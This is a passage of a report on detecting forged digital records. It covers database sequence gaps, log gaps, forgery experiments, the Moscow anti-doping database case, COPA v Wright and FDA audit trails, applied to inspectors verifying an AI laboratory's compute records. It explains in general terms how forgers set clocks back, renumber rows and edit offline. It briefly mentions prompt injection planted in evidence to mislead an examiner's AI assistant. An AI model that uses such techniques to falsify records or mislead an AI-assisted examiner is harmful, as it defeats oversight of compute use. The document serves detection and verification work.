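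The method depends on knowing how the software assigns its numbers. Some counters restart after reaching their maximum, and some programs reuse the positions of deleted entries. PostgreSQL can reserve a block of numbers for each database connection. If one connection has numbers 1 to 20 and another has 21 to 40, row 21 may well be older than row 2. Dreier and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner can remove any contradiction by splitting a series in two, for instance by assuming the clock changed halfway through. The examiner should therefore have separate evidence for the split.

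Out-of-order records have been useful in practice. Vanini and colleagues mention an investigation in which examiners found database records out of sequence because someone had overwritten others.

### Innocent gaps

Databases routinely skip numbers. PostgreSQL assigns a number as soon as a program requests one and does not reuse it if the transaction fails, since other transactions would otherwise have to wait. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* warns that its counters cannot produce numbering without gaps. MySQL also loses the numbers of cancelled transactions and may reserve more than it needs. In an example from MySQL's *AUTO_INCREMENT Handling in InnoDB*, a program adds four rows and specifies the numbers for two of them. MySQL gives the other two rows 101 and 102, but under one setting the next row gets 105 because MySQL reserved four numbers.

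The size of a gap can suggest its cause. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL services company, shows that if a connection reserves 20 numbers, uses two and closes, the next connection starts at 21. PostgreSQL also saves time by recording its counter in the write-ahead log as 32 ahead of the true value, so a crash can skip about that many numbers. A gap of 30 at the time of a known crash is therefore not unusual. A single missing number could equally come from a failed transaction or a deleted row.

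Some programs skip so many numbers that gaps are almost useless as evidence of deletion. In the forum thread *INTEGER PRIMARY KEY AUTOINCREMENT with UPSERT skips numbers* (2021), Gunter Hick explains that SQLite can use up a number when a program tries to add a row and updates an existing one instead. PostgreSQL does this too. If the laboratory's scheduler updated each job's status this way once a minute, a 24-hour job would use up 1,440 numbers, and nobody would notice one more missing because of a deleted row.

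A deletion may also leave no gap. By default, if the newest row is deleted, SQLite can reuse its number for the next row added. An optional setting prevents this by storing the highest number ever used in a separate table, but according to SQLite's documentation, ordinary commands can change that table. MySQL keeps its highest number in the redo log and its internal catalogue, where a knowledgeable forger can also reach it.

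Text logs can also have gaps for innocent reasons. A service may crash, or an administrator may reduce the level of detail it records. The security company CrowdStrike notes that when a disk is full, a program can't write new events until there is space again. Rotation can also lose lines if logrotate is set to copy the log and then empty the original, because anything a program writes between the two steps can disappear. Another logrotate option skips empty logs, so a week without events may produce no rotated file.

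An examiner should therefore find out how often the laboratory's numbering normally skips. If the job table loses one number in 200, about 240 of the first 48,213 will be missing. PostgreSQL normally writes failed commands to its error log, so the examiner can check whether each gap coincides with an error. If all but one do, the examiner should look more closely at the exception.

### The door-lock example

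Neale and colleagues propose a more systematic way to decide whether a log has lost entries, using their toy door lock. The examiner lists features that an untampered system should have, counts how many are present and divides by the length of the list. A score below a chosen threshold, 0.5 in their example, suggests tampering. They list three features for the lock:

- Nobody has put the lock in administrative mode, which a forger would need in order to change its files.
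- Any use of administrative mode is followed by entries for legitimate maintenance.
- Each time someone goes through the door, the log shows it unlocking, opening, closing and locking, in that order.

The log fails all three checks, scoring 0 out of 3. Someone has entered administrative mode, there are no entries after 03:12:09 on 12 October 2023 to explain why, and lines 5 to 8 do not follow the normal order for a person using the door. Neale and colleagues classify the log as tampered with.

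To write the list, the examiner has to state what normal behavior looks like, though a careful reader might notice the same oddities without it. An expert on the lock can also write the list for colleagues who have never seen that kind of lock. The list separates signs of the forger's activity, such as the use of administrative mode, from signs that an earlier event has lost some of its entries. Checking for both helps because a forger may hide one better than the other. Neither check will find anything if the forger removes every entry about an event and adds none.

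The scoring is much less convincing than the list. An untampered lock that has had one maintenance visit fails the check for administrative mode. If someone also once forgot to lock the door, the lock fails the check on event order too, scores 1 out of 3 and counts as tampered with. Neale and colleagues acknowledge that they give strong and weak signs equal weight, and they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

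The second example, an SQLite database of financial transactions whose numbers should be consecutive, is closer to the laboratory's job table. Some numbers are missing, but they show only that rows are absent, because the software's secure-delete setting makes the deleted rows unrecoverable. Row 36,821 is still present, but its description appears blank. Its raw bytes contain some of what the forger tried to hide, after a special character that stops SQLite from displaying the text.

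### What a gap can reveal

If row 48,213 is missing, the rows before and after it show roughly when the scheduler would have created it. They do not show how many chips the job used, or whether there was a job at all. Matching entries in other logs, such as a message from the storage server when the job saved its results, may supply some of this information.

The length of a gap sometimes limits what it could conceal. Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 chips and a monitoring log that records their use every minute. A run at the approval threshold of about 7,000 GPU-hours would occupy all the chips for about 42 minutes. A ten-minute gap could not hide an entire run of that size, but an hour-long gap could. At a laboratory with 100,000 chips, a five-minute gap would be enough.

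An unexplained gap is much stronger evidence of tampering when planned outages are recorded in advance. Suppose a laboratory's logs have 40 gaps a year with innocent causes and one from a forgery. Without a record of planned outages, inspectors have to investigate all 41. If the laboratory announced 36 of the outages in advance, they have only five to investigate.

The announcements have to reach the inspectors before the outages. Otherwise, a forger who deletes a March record in June can add a March outage to the laboratory's calendar. If the inspectors already have the March announcements, the forger would have had to plan the deletion three months earlier. Crashes are harder because nobody can announce them in advance, but the laboratory could report each one within a day.

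### Renumbering the whole log

A forger can close a gap by renumbering everything after it. In a job table with 60,000 rows, hiding the deletion of row 48,213 this way means changing 11,787 numbers. The new numbers may no longer match many other records.

Some of those records are on the same system. The database's counter may still be at 60,000 when the last row is 59,999. The scheduler's log, the names of result folders and any tables that refer to jobs by number would all have the old numbering. The file headers in the systemd journal would also have to match. An informed forger can alter all of these, but missing even one would leave a first-order trace.

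Copies elsewhere are harder to change. Engineers may have mentioned job numbers in emails to a chip supplier, or saved reports on their own laptops. Logrotate can email old logs to a chosen address instead of deleting them, and the forger may not control that mailbox. If each record contained a digest of the one before it, renumbering would change every later digest, and the new digests would not match any that an outside custodian already held.

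Even a few old references can show where the deletion happened. If an email from April about job 47,900 matches the table, but one about job 48,600 describes what is now job 48,599, somebody has removed a row between those two jobs. Each further reference in that range narrows the search.

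## How often forgeries are detected, and the limit on detection

In experiments, examiners recognised most of the forgeries. However, an informed forger can reach every trace on the laboratory's own machines, from the write-ahead log to the snapshots, and could in principle edit row 48,213 without leaving a trace.

### The full-control argument

Böhme, Freiling and colleagues (2009), in *Multimedia Forensics Is Not Computer Forensics*, argue that a sufficiently careful forger can hide every digital trace of what they did. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

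1. The examiner sees only stored bits.
2. The forger can set all of those bits.
3. Some honest history would have produced the same bits.
4. Therefore, no examination of those bits can tell the forgery from an honest record.

The conclusion holds even with better tools, because every forensic test is a procedure applied to bits, and the same bits always give the same result.

The first premise describes ordinary practice, since examiners normally copy a disk and work only on the copy. A bit carries no sign of having once had the other value, whereas rubbing out a figure on paper disturbs the fibres. Böhme and colleagues point out that a forger working with physical objects can never be sure of having dealt with every trace, but a computer has a finite number of possible states, and a forger can put it into the one they choose.

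The second premise is true of an informed forger at the laboratory if the inspectors rely only on the laboratory's machines. Such a forger can alter most of the data with administrator rights and the rest by editing it offline.

For the third premise, the honest history is one in which the job really used 1,200 GPU-hours. The forger needs to produce a set of bits that the scheduler, database and file system could have written in that history. Those bits must also be ones that honest laboratories commonly produce, because an examiner can take into account how likely an honest laboratory is to leave them. For example, an honest administrator might rebuild the job database for no reason three weeks before an inspection, but a forger is much more likely to do so.

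The usual reply is that such a state is very hard to reach. A 100-gigabyte disk holds 800 billion bits, and Böhme and colleagues accept that forgers often fail to control everything that matters. But they note that a forger doesn't have to search all the possible states, because a second computer that simulates the first can produce a plausible one. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues are more optimistic about detection and suspect that a perfect forgery may be impossible once metadata is involved, because correcting one timestamp or pointer often makes another wrong.

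The chance of hiding an edit can depend heavily on the forger's skill. Suppose the forger must get 50 separate pieces of data right. A forger who gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, has an 8% chance of making no mistakes (0.95^50). If the error rate is 0.2%, the chance rises to 90%. These error rates are invented, but they show how forgery could be very hard for a student and feasible for an expert team.

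### The Erlangen experiments

Schneider pointed out in a 2022 talk that nobody would notice a good forgery, so real cases can't show how often forgeries succeed. Researchers at the university in Erlangen, Germany, have instead run seven experiments in which they knew which evidence was forged. In five, students altered a copy of a computer's disk or memory. The researchers mixed these forgeries with unaltered originals, and the students then judged whether copies from the mixture were forged. The other two were team contests at conferences of DFRWS, a digital forensics organisation.

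| Type of forgery and who judged it | Forgeries judged correctly | Originals judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Added browser evidence, students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Added browser evidence, with less control for the forger, students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Added memory evidence, students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Added memory evidence, professionals | 75 of 91 (82%) | 84 of 92 (91%) |
| Removed browser evidence, students | 20 of 31 (65%) | 12 of 12 |
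| Removed browser evidence, students (repeat) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Removed browser evidence, professionals | 34 of 54 (63%) | 30 of 47 (64%) |

The first two experiments come from Freiling and Hösch's *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (2018). Students had to make a Linux disk look as if somebody had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures from it. They worked offline and could use any tool and change any bit, so they had the full control that the argument assumes. They spent about nine hours on average, and the examiners recognised all six forgeries they judged. Because the sample was so small, the true detection rate could still be as low as 61%.

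In a talk transcribed in Forensic Focus' *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Hösch explained the one false accusation. After a long search, the examiner had found log entries showing that automatic clock-setting was off and concluded that somebody had tampered with the disk. The researchers never learned why the entries were there, but they knew tampering was not the cause. Another student had deleted log files, which made the tampering obvious but hard to prove. The examiner of that disk took longer than any other in the experiment.

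In the second experiment, each forger had to write a program to make the changes, and the researchers ran it on the disk. This took more effort than editing the disk directly, and the forgeries were easier to detect. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that taking away even part of a forger's control helps the examiner.

Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, studied tampering with main memory, which holds the data a computer is working on. The students had to plant evidence that a suspect's laptop had connected to an illegal server and run commands on it. They spent 15 hours on average, and the two whose forgeries went undetected spent longer than the others. One of the two examiners they fooled had spent only an hour on the analysis, while the examiners who recognised a forgery had spent about six hours on average.

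Six students set up a new computer that matched the story, copied its memory and corrected the details that didn't fit, rather than altering the memory copy they were given. This method resembles the simulation that Böhme and colleagues describe. One of the two undetected forgeries came from this group. Examiners caught others because of conflicting times or missing traces of the program that should have made the copy.

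The professionals' seemingly strong results with memory evidence come from a selected group. Fifteen teams with 66 members in total took part in the 105-minute contest, but Schneider, Wolf and Freiling counted only the five teams that stayed for the whole contest, judged enough copies and did not mostly guess. One of those five still gave increasingly random answers towards the end. The winning team's only wrong answer was apparently a test entry.

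The last three experiments, by Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, were about removing evidence of a visit to a website. The instructions for the first were so unclear that the researchers had to change the background story partway through. Students disagreed, for example, about whether wiping the entire browser history counted as a success. The researchers consider this experiment a failure and repeated it with clearer instructions. The detection rate rose from 65% to 90%, but they warn against drawing conclusions from either figure because the students differed so much in skill and motivation.

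Professionals did much worse at recognising removals in the second contest. They got only 64 of 101 copies right, when guessing would have got about half right. Some teams guessed even though wrong answers lost them points.

None of the experiments involved changing a number in a database. Editing row 48,213 combines both kinds of task, since the forger has to remove every 12,000 and insert a convincing 1,200 in its place.

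### What a verdict of "forged" is worth

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has edited its records, and an examiner then concludes that it has. How much this should change their estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict for a forged record divided by its probability for a genuine one.

In the memory contest, the professionals judged 75 of 91 forgeries (82.4%) and 8 of 92 originals (8.7%) to be forged, so a forgery was about 9.5 times as likely as an original to be judged forged. In the removal contest, they judged 34 of 54 forgeries (63.0%) and 17 of 47 originals (36.2%) to be forged, a ratio of only 1.7.

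A 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

| Error rates taken from | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after the verdict "forged" | Suspicion after the verdict "original" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contest | 9.5 | 51% | 2% |
| Removal contest | 1.7 | 16% | 6% |

The first result can be this low even though the examiners were right 87% of the time, because honest laboratories outnumber forgers. If 100 of 1,000 laboratories had edited their records, the examiners would correctly accuse about 82 of the forgers but also about 78 of the 900 honest laboratories. With the error rates from the removal contest, they would accuse 63 forgers and about 326 honest laboratories.

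The students' repeat of the removal experiment gives a ratio of 6.3, which would raise the suspicion to 41%. The failed first attempt had no false accusations, but it included only 12 originals. Examiners who wrongly accused 22% of originals would still have about a one in 20 chance of clearing all 12.

A second opinion helps if the two examiners make independent mistakes. Two verdicts of "forged" at the memory contest's error rates would then raise the estimated probability of forgery from 10% to 91%. In practice, the same odd but innocent log entry might mislead both examiners.

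Inspectors can examine the evidence behind a verdict. These ratios are averages over strong evidence, weak evidence and guesses, whereas an archived log file that still contains the 12,000 is a specific contradiction that the laboratory can try to explain. One of the top two teams in the removal contest tried to recreate the original computer to learn what normal data looked like. Inspectors could likewise recreate the laboratory's scheduler and database, which would help them avoid mistaking a harmless oddity for a forgery.

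### How students edited a running computer

The Erlangen experiments show that forgers often fail but give limited insight into what goes wrong while they work. Vanini, Gruber and colleagues examined this more closely for live editing. In autumn 2023, they gave students a Windows 10 virtual machine and its administrator password. In the scenario, the computer's owner had downloaded certain rhinoceros pictures after learning from an email that they were illegal. The students had two weeks to make it look as if the download had happened before the email arrived. Seventeen began the study and ten completed the task.

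Half of them moved the email to a later time, and the other half moved the download to an earlier one. Several chose to change the email because that involved fewer files and so fewer chances to make a mistake. Vanini, Gruber and colleagues report that three others did not change the email because the mail server might have a copy that showed the true time and that they could not alter.

Three of the ten students tried to avoid creating second-order traces, mainly by choosing tools carefully. Two largely ignored them, one because removing them seemed practically impossible. The other five tried to remove the traces of their edits, then the traces of that removal, and so on. The student who went furthest found each round harder than the last and described the task as a chain of issues.

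All ten began with the email program's or browser's own files, and only a few got as far as the file system's journals. Mistakes were common. One student accidentally gave every timestamp the same value, and another meant to overwrite a small amount of data but overwrote all the free space on the disk. Nine checked their work, but only three used forensic tools.

This study can't show how often an examiner would have caught the students, because nobody judged the results in a blind test. Vanini and colleagues also say that ten students from similar backgrounds, working on a single scenario, are too few to represent how forgers behave in general. The study is mainly useful for showing why live editing is difficult.

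### What makes data hard to alter

Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger offer a more general way to compare sources of evidence. They score each source from 1 to 3 on seven factors, where 3 means that it is easy to alter. For example, Windows keeps two creation dates for a file. On a computer with a timestamp-changing tool, the first date scores 3 for available software because the tool can change it, while the second scores 1. If the two dates disagree, the second is therefore more reliable.

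The scores depend on the user as well as the data. For example, some Windows records of USB devices score 3 for permissions on a home computer whose owner is an administrator, but 1 on a company computer whose user has no such rights. Vanini and colleagues warn against adding up the scores, because a 3 for one factor does not mean the same as a 3 for another.

The table applies each factor to an informed forger at the laboratory:

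| Factor | What protects the data from an ordinary user | Does it stop an informed forger? |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The file is hidden | No, the forger knows where to look |
| Permissions | Only administrators can change the file | No, the forger is an administrator |
| Editing software | The computer has no suitable program | No, the forger can use one on another machine |
| Signs of access | Use of an editing program may leave traces | Not reliably, because offline editing avoids many of them |
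| Encryption | The user has no key | Only if somebody outside the laboratory holds the key |
| File format | The format is undocumented | Rarely, because the formats of many common databases and file systems are well known |
| Organisation of the data | Free text is hard to change automatically | No, and a job table is highly structured |

The factors still help rank evidence when the suspect is an ordinary employee. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger don't include records on outside servers in their examples, although the students in the live-editing study worried about those records.

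### Students compared with a state laboratory

Hösch thought full control was realistic mainly for attackers such as secret services, which have the staff, experience and money. A state trying to hide a training run would have the same advantages. It could assign a team of database and file system experts to the forgery for weeks, whereas the students in the first Erlangen experiment spent nine hours on average. The team could rehearse on copies of the laboratory's machines, run every known forensic tool on the result and start again if anything looked wrong. The students generally submitted a forgery without knowing how an examiner would check it.

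AI is likely to help the forger too. In 2023, the three least experienced students who prepared for the live-editing task caught up with the others by reading, experimenting and asking AI systems questions. Much of the difficulty in these studies was careful bookkeeping across many files, which is the kind of work software can take over. *ForensicsData* (2025) describes using language models to generate realistic artificial data about malware for testing forensic tools. Nobody in these experiments tested whether AI-generated records could fool an examiner.

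Examiners can also use AI, for instance to compare far more records than they could read themselves. However, *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes how text planted in the evidence can mislead an examiner's AI assistant, and human reviewers may not notice.

Inspectors have some advantages over the experiments' examiners. A student had to make only one computer consistent, but a laboratory's records are spread across schedulers, storage servers, monitoring systems and employees' laptops. Inspectors can also interview staff and ask for documents, while the examiners had only the copy. But the examiners knew which website or network connection to look for and that about half the copies were forged. Inspectors may have to search 60,000 rows without knowing whether any are false.

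Vanini, Gruber and colleagues cite the Moscow anti-doping case as evidence that even state forgers leave traces. The case shows that state-backed forgeries can fail, but not how often they do, because successful forgeries never become known.

Other research does little to fill this gap. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues found that 93 of the 123 papers in their review used experiments, but only five shared their data, so other researchers often can't test their own methods on the same forgeries. Inspectors should therefore not assume they would catch 82% of a state's forgeries, or even 63%. The experiments suggest that a hurried or inexperienced forger will probably make a mistake, but they give almost no evidence about a well-prepared team.

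### The premise a defender can break

Physical evidence would get around the first premise, because the examiner would no longer be limited to stored bits. Böhme and colleagues mention wear, temperature and leftover physical marks on storage devices. Heavy wear on a drive might show that the laboratory wrote a lot of data, but not that somebody changed row 48,213. Such evidence could support other findings but would rarely be enough to expose an edit of one figure.

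The third premise is even harder to dispute, because an honest laboratory can always run a 1,200-GPU-hour job, which would create an honest history in which the table contains that number.

A defender can break only the second premise, by giving the examiner some bits that the forger cannot set. Böhme and colleagues give the example of Oliver North, a US official in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, who overlooked evidence on backup tapes. Even a forger who knows about a tape may be unable to change it if somebody else holds it.

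A digest of the original row would work the same way if an outside custodian received it before the edit on 10 June. The forger could still make the records on every machine at the laboratory consistent with the false figure of 1,200 GPU-hours, but the edited row would not match the custodian's digest.

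## Cases in which edited records were examined

In the Moscow anti-doping laboratory case, the forgers controlled every machine that held the records, but a whistle-blower had already given investigators a copy of the database. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's award, *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), describes what the examiners found on the disks and how the Russian side explained it.

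### What the Moscow laboratory had to hand over

The Moscow laboratory tested athletes' urine for banned drugs and stored the results in a MySQL database called the LIMS (laboratory information management system). In 2016, an investigator working for WADA reported that Russian officials were using the laboratory to protect athletes who doped. When a first test suggested doping, a deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to "save" the sample. The laboratory then stopped testing it, reported it as negative and falsified the result in its own database.

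In September 2018, WADA readmitted RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, on condition that WADA received an authentic copy of the laboratory's data by 31 December. WADA had already received an extract of the database from the whistle-blower in October 2017. The extract covered samples from January 2012 to August 2015 and included suspicious first results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up. WADA needed the full data to find out which of these results were real cases of doping.

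By then, the Russian Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory and was running a criminal investigation. A WADA team travelled to Moscow on 17 December 2018 but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on access. A second team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019. The data came from the LIMS server, a second server called Server One, 19 computers attached to test instruments and three hard drives that the committee supplied.

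### Changes before and during the copying

WADA's investigators examined the copies with forensic experts from the University of Lausanne. RUSADA disputed the laboratory administrator's motives but not the experts' list of what he had done, and the panel of three arbitrators accepted the list:

| Date | Clock set back to | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | 12 November 2015, then 11 August 2015 | Creation and deletion of files on the LIMS server; deletion of at least 450 database backups from 2016; overwriting of free space on the main disk; formatting of the second disk |
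| 1–9 January 2019 | | Deletion of 19,982 files and folders, from the LIMS server and the instrument computers |
| 8 January | 23 May 2015 | Replacement of the whole database with another version; deletion of 632 database files |
| 9 January | | Deletion of the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 10 January | | Deletion of 101 sequence files and 137 PDFs |
| 16 January | 19 August 2015 | On Server One, formatting of a second disk and overwriting of free space on the main one |

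At least 9,799 of the 19,982 items were test files from 2012 to 2015. Nearly all of these were sequence files, which list the samples in an instrument's run. The administrator also removed many of his own commands from the servers' command logs.

The last set of changes took place while WADA's team was in the building. Russian officials had warned the team that Server One might not restart if anyone removed its drives, and offered to transfer its contents to a new server first. WADA agreed. On the day the transfer finished, the administrator set the clock back and overwrote the free space.

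The panel's findings cover only November 2018 to January 2019, but some evidence had probably disappeared earlier. A report by WADA's compliance committee, obtained by TASS, dates some removals to 2016 or 2017. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) quotes WADA's investigators, who found that somebody had deleted a vast number of files from 12 instrument computers between 21 and 25 July 2016, after the first public report on the doping scheme came out on 18 July.

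### How the examiners found the changes

Overwriting free space destroys only the remnants already there. The administrator overwrote the free space on the LIMS server's main disk on 17 December and replaced the database on 8 January. The old database therefore left new remnants, and the examiners carved its tables from the disk.

Vanini and colleagues summarise the examiners' method in five steps:

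1. They carved old backups and database files from the disks.
2. They compared these versions to see which rows somebody had added, deleted or changed.
3. They built carving tools for the tables where they had found differences.
4. They searched those tables for records that survived only as deleted data, and for records out of sequence.
5. They compared the times inside the databases with the file system's timestamps. For example, a file that supposedly last changed in May 2015 cannot contain a record from 2016.

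Two recovered backups, from 6 and 9 January 2019, were especially useful. Between those dates, somebody had changed the results of at least three samples:

- A track and field athlete's sample from 2013 had a ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related hormone, of more than 4:1. The later backup gave 2.3:1, which was too low to require further investigation.
- A skater's sample from 2012 had tested positive for furosemide, a banned diuretic, and a second test had confirmed it. Both records had gone.
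- A curler's sample from 2013 had a confirmed ratio of more than 7:1. The confirmation had gone.

Like the edit in row 48,213, the first of these edits lowered a single number below the threshold at which somebody would have looked more closely.

The examiners also found forged messages. Laboratory staff used an internal messaging system that stored messages in the same database. In August 2019, Russia's sports minister sent WADA a letter about messages that seemed to show the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, and his deputy extorting money from athletes. Rodchenkov had exposed the doping scheme.

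Message 309, from 2 July 2013, had originally been a short note to the deputy director: "Tim, we will soon be giving it." In the database that WADA copied, it was a long message from the deputy to Rodchenkov about making samples look dirty so that athletes would pay them. The examiners had four kinds of evidence that somebody had altered this message and two others:

- The LIMS kept a table of everything its users did, including the messages they sent. The entries for these messages were missing from the live database, but a deleted copy of the table contained the original texts.
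- Message numbers should rise with time. Messages 309 and 311 originally dated from 10:55 and 10:59, so message 310 should fall between them. The forger had moved message 309 to 11:05, which put it after message 310.
- Where a forged text was too long for the original's space in the file, MySQL had split it into two pieces. The examiners found no other split messages.
- The order in which MySQL had written data to the table, together with the modification times, placed the changes between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

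### What the outside copy added

The examiners compared the whistle-blower's copy with the database from January 2019 and found the same three altered messages, ten messages that appeared only in the 2019 database and 25 that appeared only in the whistle-blower's copy. Those 25 implicated the laboratory's head of sample reception, who, as a witness in other cases, had denied Rodchenkov's claims.

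| Finding | Remnants on the Moscow disks | Whistle-blower's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock changes and mass deletions | Enough to establish them | No direct evidence, because the copy was older |
| Three changed test results | Two recovered backups disagreed | Matched the earlier backup |
| Three altered messages | Enough to establish them | Matched the recovered originals |
| Ten added and 25 deleted messages | Supporting evidence | Identified which messages they were |

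RUSADA reasonably objected that the copy came from an anonymous source, without documents showing who had held it since 2015, and that RUSADA had received only part of it because WADA wanted to protect the source. Paul Wang, RUSADA's forensic expert, argued that nobody could verify that the copy was genuine. Somebody hostile to the Russian authorities might have forged it.

The panel started with the remnants and concluded from them alone that somebody had altered the three messages. The copy matched the recovered originals, and WADA had held it for more than a year before the alterations, so the panel trusted it on the other 35 messages too. WADA's lawyer asked Wang how messages from the copy could appear among the deleted data of a later database if they had never been real. Wang suggested that the whistle-blower might have planted them, but the panel's president ruled this out because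 there was no evidence for it. Wang then said he had no explanation.

The copy was far more complete than the remnants from the Moscow laboratory's own disks. Those were fragments, and an examiner with nothing else could not have known how much was missing. But the remnants were hard to blame on the whistle-blower, and without them the copy would have been one party's word against another's.

### The Russian explanations and the decision

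The Russian side said that all the administrator's changes were maintenance:

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| He deleted the 450 backups to free up disk space | About 93% of the disk was already free |
| He set back the clock because the database was unstable, as his predecessor had advised | A report by the security company Kaspersky, which RUSADA itself submitted, found no sign of instability |
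| He deleted unnecessary files in January as a matter of routine | The disks had no trace of similar deletions in earlier years, and 79% of the files dated from 2008 to 2017 |
| He removed commands from the log so that he would not rerun them by accident | This does not explain why he ran them |

The Russian experts also argued that the messages were identical in every version of the database, including the recovered ones. Under cross-examination, one of them accepted that this was true only of the live records, and WADA's evidence came from the deleted records.

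The administrator gave a written statement but did not appear for questioning. RUSADA said he had pneumonia but produced no medical evidence, so the panel gave his statement very little weight. It found his earlier silence even more damaging. WADA and the Russian authorities had corresponded at length about preserving the data, and the panel thought it implausible that anyone would make such extensive changes for honest reasons without telling WADA at the first opportunity.

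In October 2019, the sports ministry gave WADA more data to support these explanations, including database backups that had supposedly been on the administrator's computer. WADA's experts found signs that somebody had altered the data only days earlier, and the backups contained the forged messages. RUSADA did not rely on this material at the hearing.

The panel had to decide only whether the data was more likely than not inauthentic, but it considered this proved even under the stricter general standard of Swiss law. It did not find that RUSADA had made the changes, and did not need to, because RUSADA had accepted an obligation to get authentic data to WADA and the data was not authentic. The panel imposed restrictions, including on the use of Russia's flag at the Olympics, for two years instead of the four WADA had requested. RUSADA (2021) strongly disagreed with the findings on manipulation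 but decided not to challenge the award.

Even so, the forgers partly succeeded. Inside the Games reported that WADA's investigators thought the changes had seriously harmed the cases against up to 145 of the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples. The LIMS server's second disk contained only zeros, and nobody could establish what had been on it. RUSADA pointed out that WADA's experts had no forensic way to tell whether anyone had altered a raw data file from a test instrument. Similarly, inspectors might prove that an AI laboratory had edited its job table without learning how many GPU-hours the laboratory had used.

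### COPA v Wright

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, attempted something similar in an English court with documents from his own computers. He claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, and the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, sued to establish that he was not. Wright relied on documents supposedly dating from the years before Bitcoin's launch. The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024) is 150 pages long.

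Wright initially controlled what the examiners could see. His side disclosed documents in 28 batches, some during the trial, and ignored COPA's requests for full disk images until the judge ordered him to provide one.

COPA's forensic expert, Patrick Madden, submitted his first report on 1 September 2023. Wright later produced new documents, most of them from a disk image that he presented as a time capsule from 31 October 2007. In its *Schedule of Dr Wright's Further Forged Documents* (2024), COPA noted that all but one of the new documents were in formats with little or no internal metadata, such as plain text, and that none of the documents in his original disclosure were in such formats. COPA inferred that he had read Madden's report and picked formats that gave an examiner less to analyse. This was one party's allegation, but a forger who knew how documents are examined would have good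 reason to choose those formats.

The disk image contained evidence of editing, so choosing plain text did not hide it. HackerNoon's *Was Dr Wright's Bitcoin Precursor Just a Modern Day Prank* reproduces a passage of the judgment giving COPA's reasons for calling one page of notes a forgery. The page was one of 71 documents that somebody had inserted into the image, and the experts on both sides agreed that all 71 were manipulated. A comparison of deleted data with the disclosed version indicated that somebody had added the page between 17 and 19 September 2023, with the computer's clock set back to 2007.

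Other evidence came from outside Wright's disks. He dated some handwritten minutes to 2007, but the notepad's manufacturer had records showing that it designed the pad in 2009 and first shipped it in 2012. Wright could not edit those records, so the manufacturer was in effect an outside custodian.

Wright blamed some of the oddities on his complex computer systems and on colleagues who had worked on the same files, but his own experts did not support this explanation. *Written judgment delivered in COPA v Wright trial*, by COPA's solicitors Bird & Bird, quotes the judge's conclusion that Wright had deliberately produced false documents and lied repeatedly about them.

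### Setting back the clock

The forgers in both cases changed the computer's clock. This has an advantage over altering timestamps one by one because the operating system gives the false date to every file it writes, and programs usually put the same date in their own logs. In Moscow, the examiners also recovered deleted scripts that exported database tables and loaded them again while the clock was wrong, which gave whole tables an earlier date.

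However, changing the clock does not reset message or transaction numbers. It can also leave a command in the log, and somebody has to correct the clock afterwards. On 8 January 2019, the Moscow administrator tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, setting the server to 1 August. Anything the server wrote before he fixed this would have been dated almost seven months ahead.

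Vanini and colleagues describe another way to detect a false clock. It uses time anchors, which are records that contain one time from the computer's own clock and one from an outside source. An email, for example, might include the times when the computer saved it and when an outside mail server handled it. Clock drift could explain a difference of a few seconds but not one of three years. At the AI laboratory, a forger who set the database server back to March while editing row 48,213 would also have to consider every other machine that connected to it that day and recorded the time as June.

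### Audit trails in drug factories

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely look for altered records. Drug makers commonly test their products by chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and plots each one as a peak whose size shows how much of it is present. The instrument's software can keep an audit trail, a list of who ran, changed or deleted each test and when. When the FDA finds serious problems, it may send the company a warning letter, which it usually publishes.

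Some letters describe staff who made no effort to avoid the audit trail. At the Czech company Interpharm Praha, laboratory staff could delete results and redraw peaks by hand. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that more than 5,000 of the trail's roughly 9,000 entries were for such actions. In another letter, quoted in Ofni Systems' *Warning letter failure to maintain complete data*, the trail showed that somebody had permanently deleted a test. An analyst told the inspector that the laboratory routinely ran more tests than it needed and deleted the undesirable results. The software had recorded the deletions, but the practice apparently continued until an outsider read the trail.

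Inspectors learn much less when the audit trail is off. Ofni Systems' *Warning letter no audit trail function was enabled* quotes a letter about a folder named "Test", from which analysts could delete data. The folder had no audit trail, and the company could not establish what the analysts had tested, who had done it or when they had deleted the files. Even an honest company would have no way to show that the missing tests were harmless.

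Shared accounts make an audit trail less useful even when it is on. *Ava Inc* (2026), an FDA warning letter from April, describes a company whose staff shared one username and password for its liquid chromatography equipment. Analysts also had administrator rights to change and delete data. Inspectors found deleted test sequences in the computer's recycle bin. The company blamed an employee who had broken its rules and a software update that had let users bypass access restrictions. The FDA considered this response inadequate.

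The FDA generally asks for more than an explanation of the deleted files. *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail* reports that, after another inspection, the agency asked how the company would trace files that had incorrect timestamps and no audit trail. In a letter of 10 April 2026 to Fareva Amboise, it asked whether each system had individual user accounts, how the company would prevent deletions and keep the original data, and how it reviewed its audit trails, according to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*.

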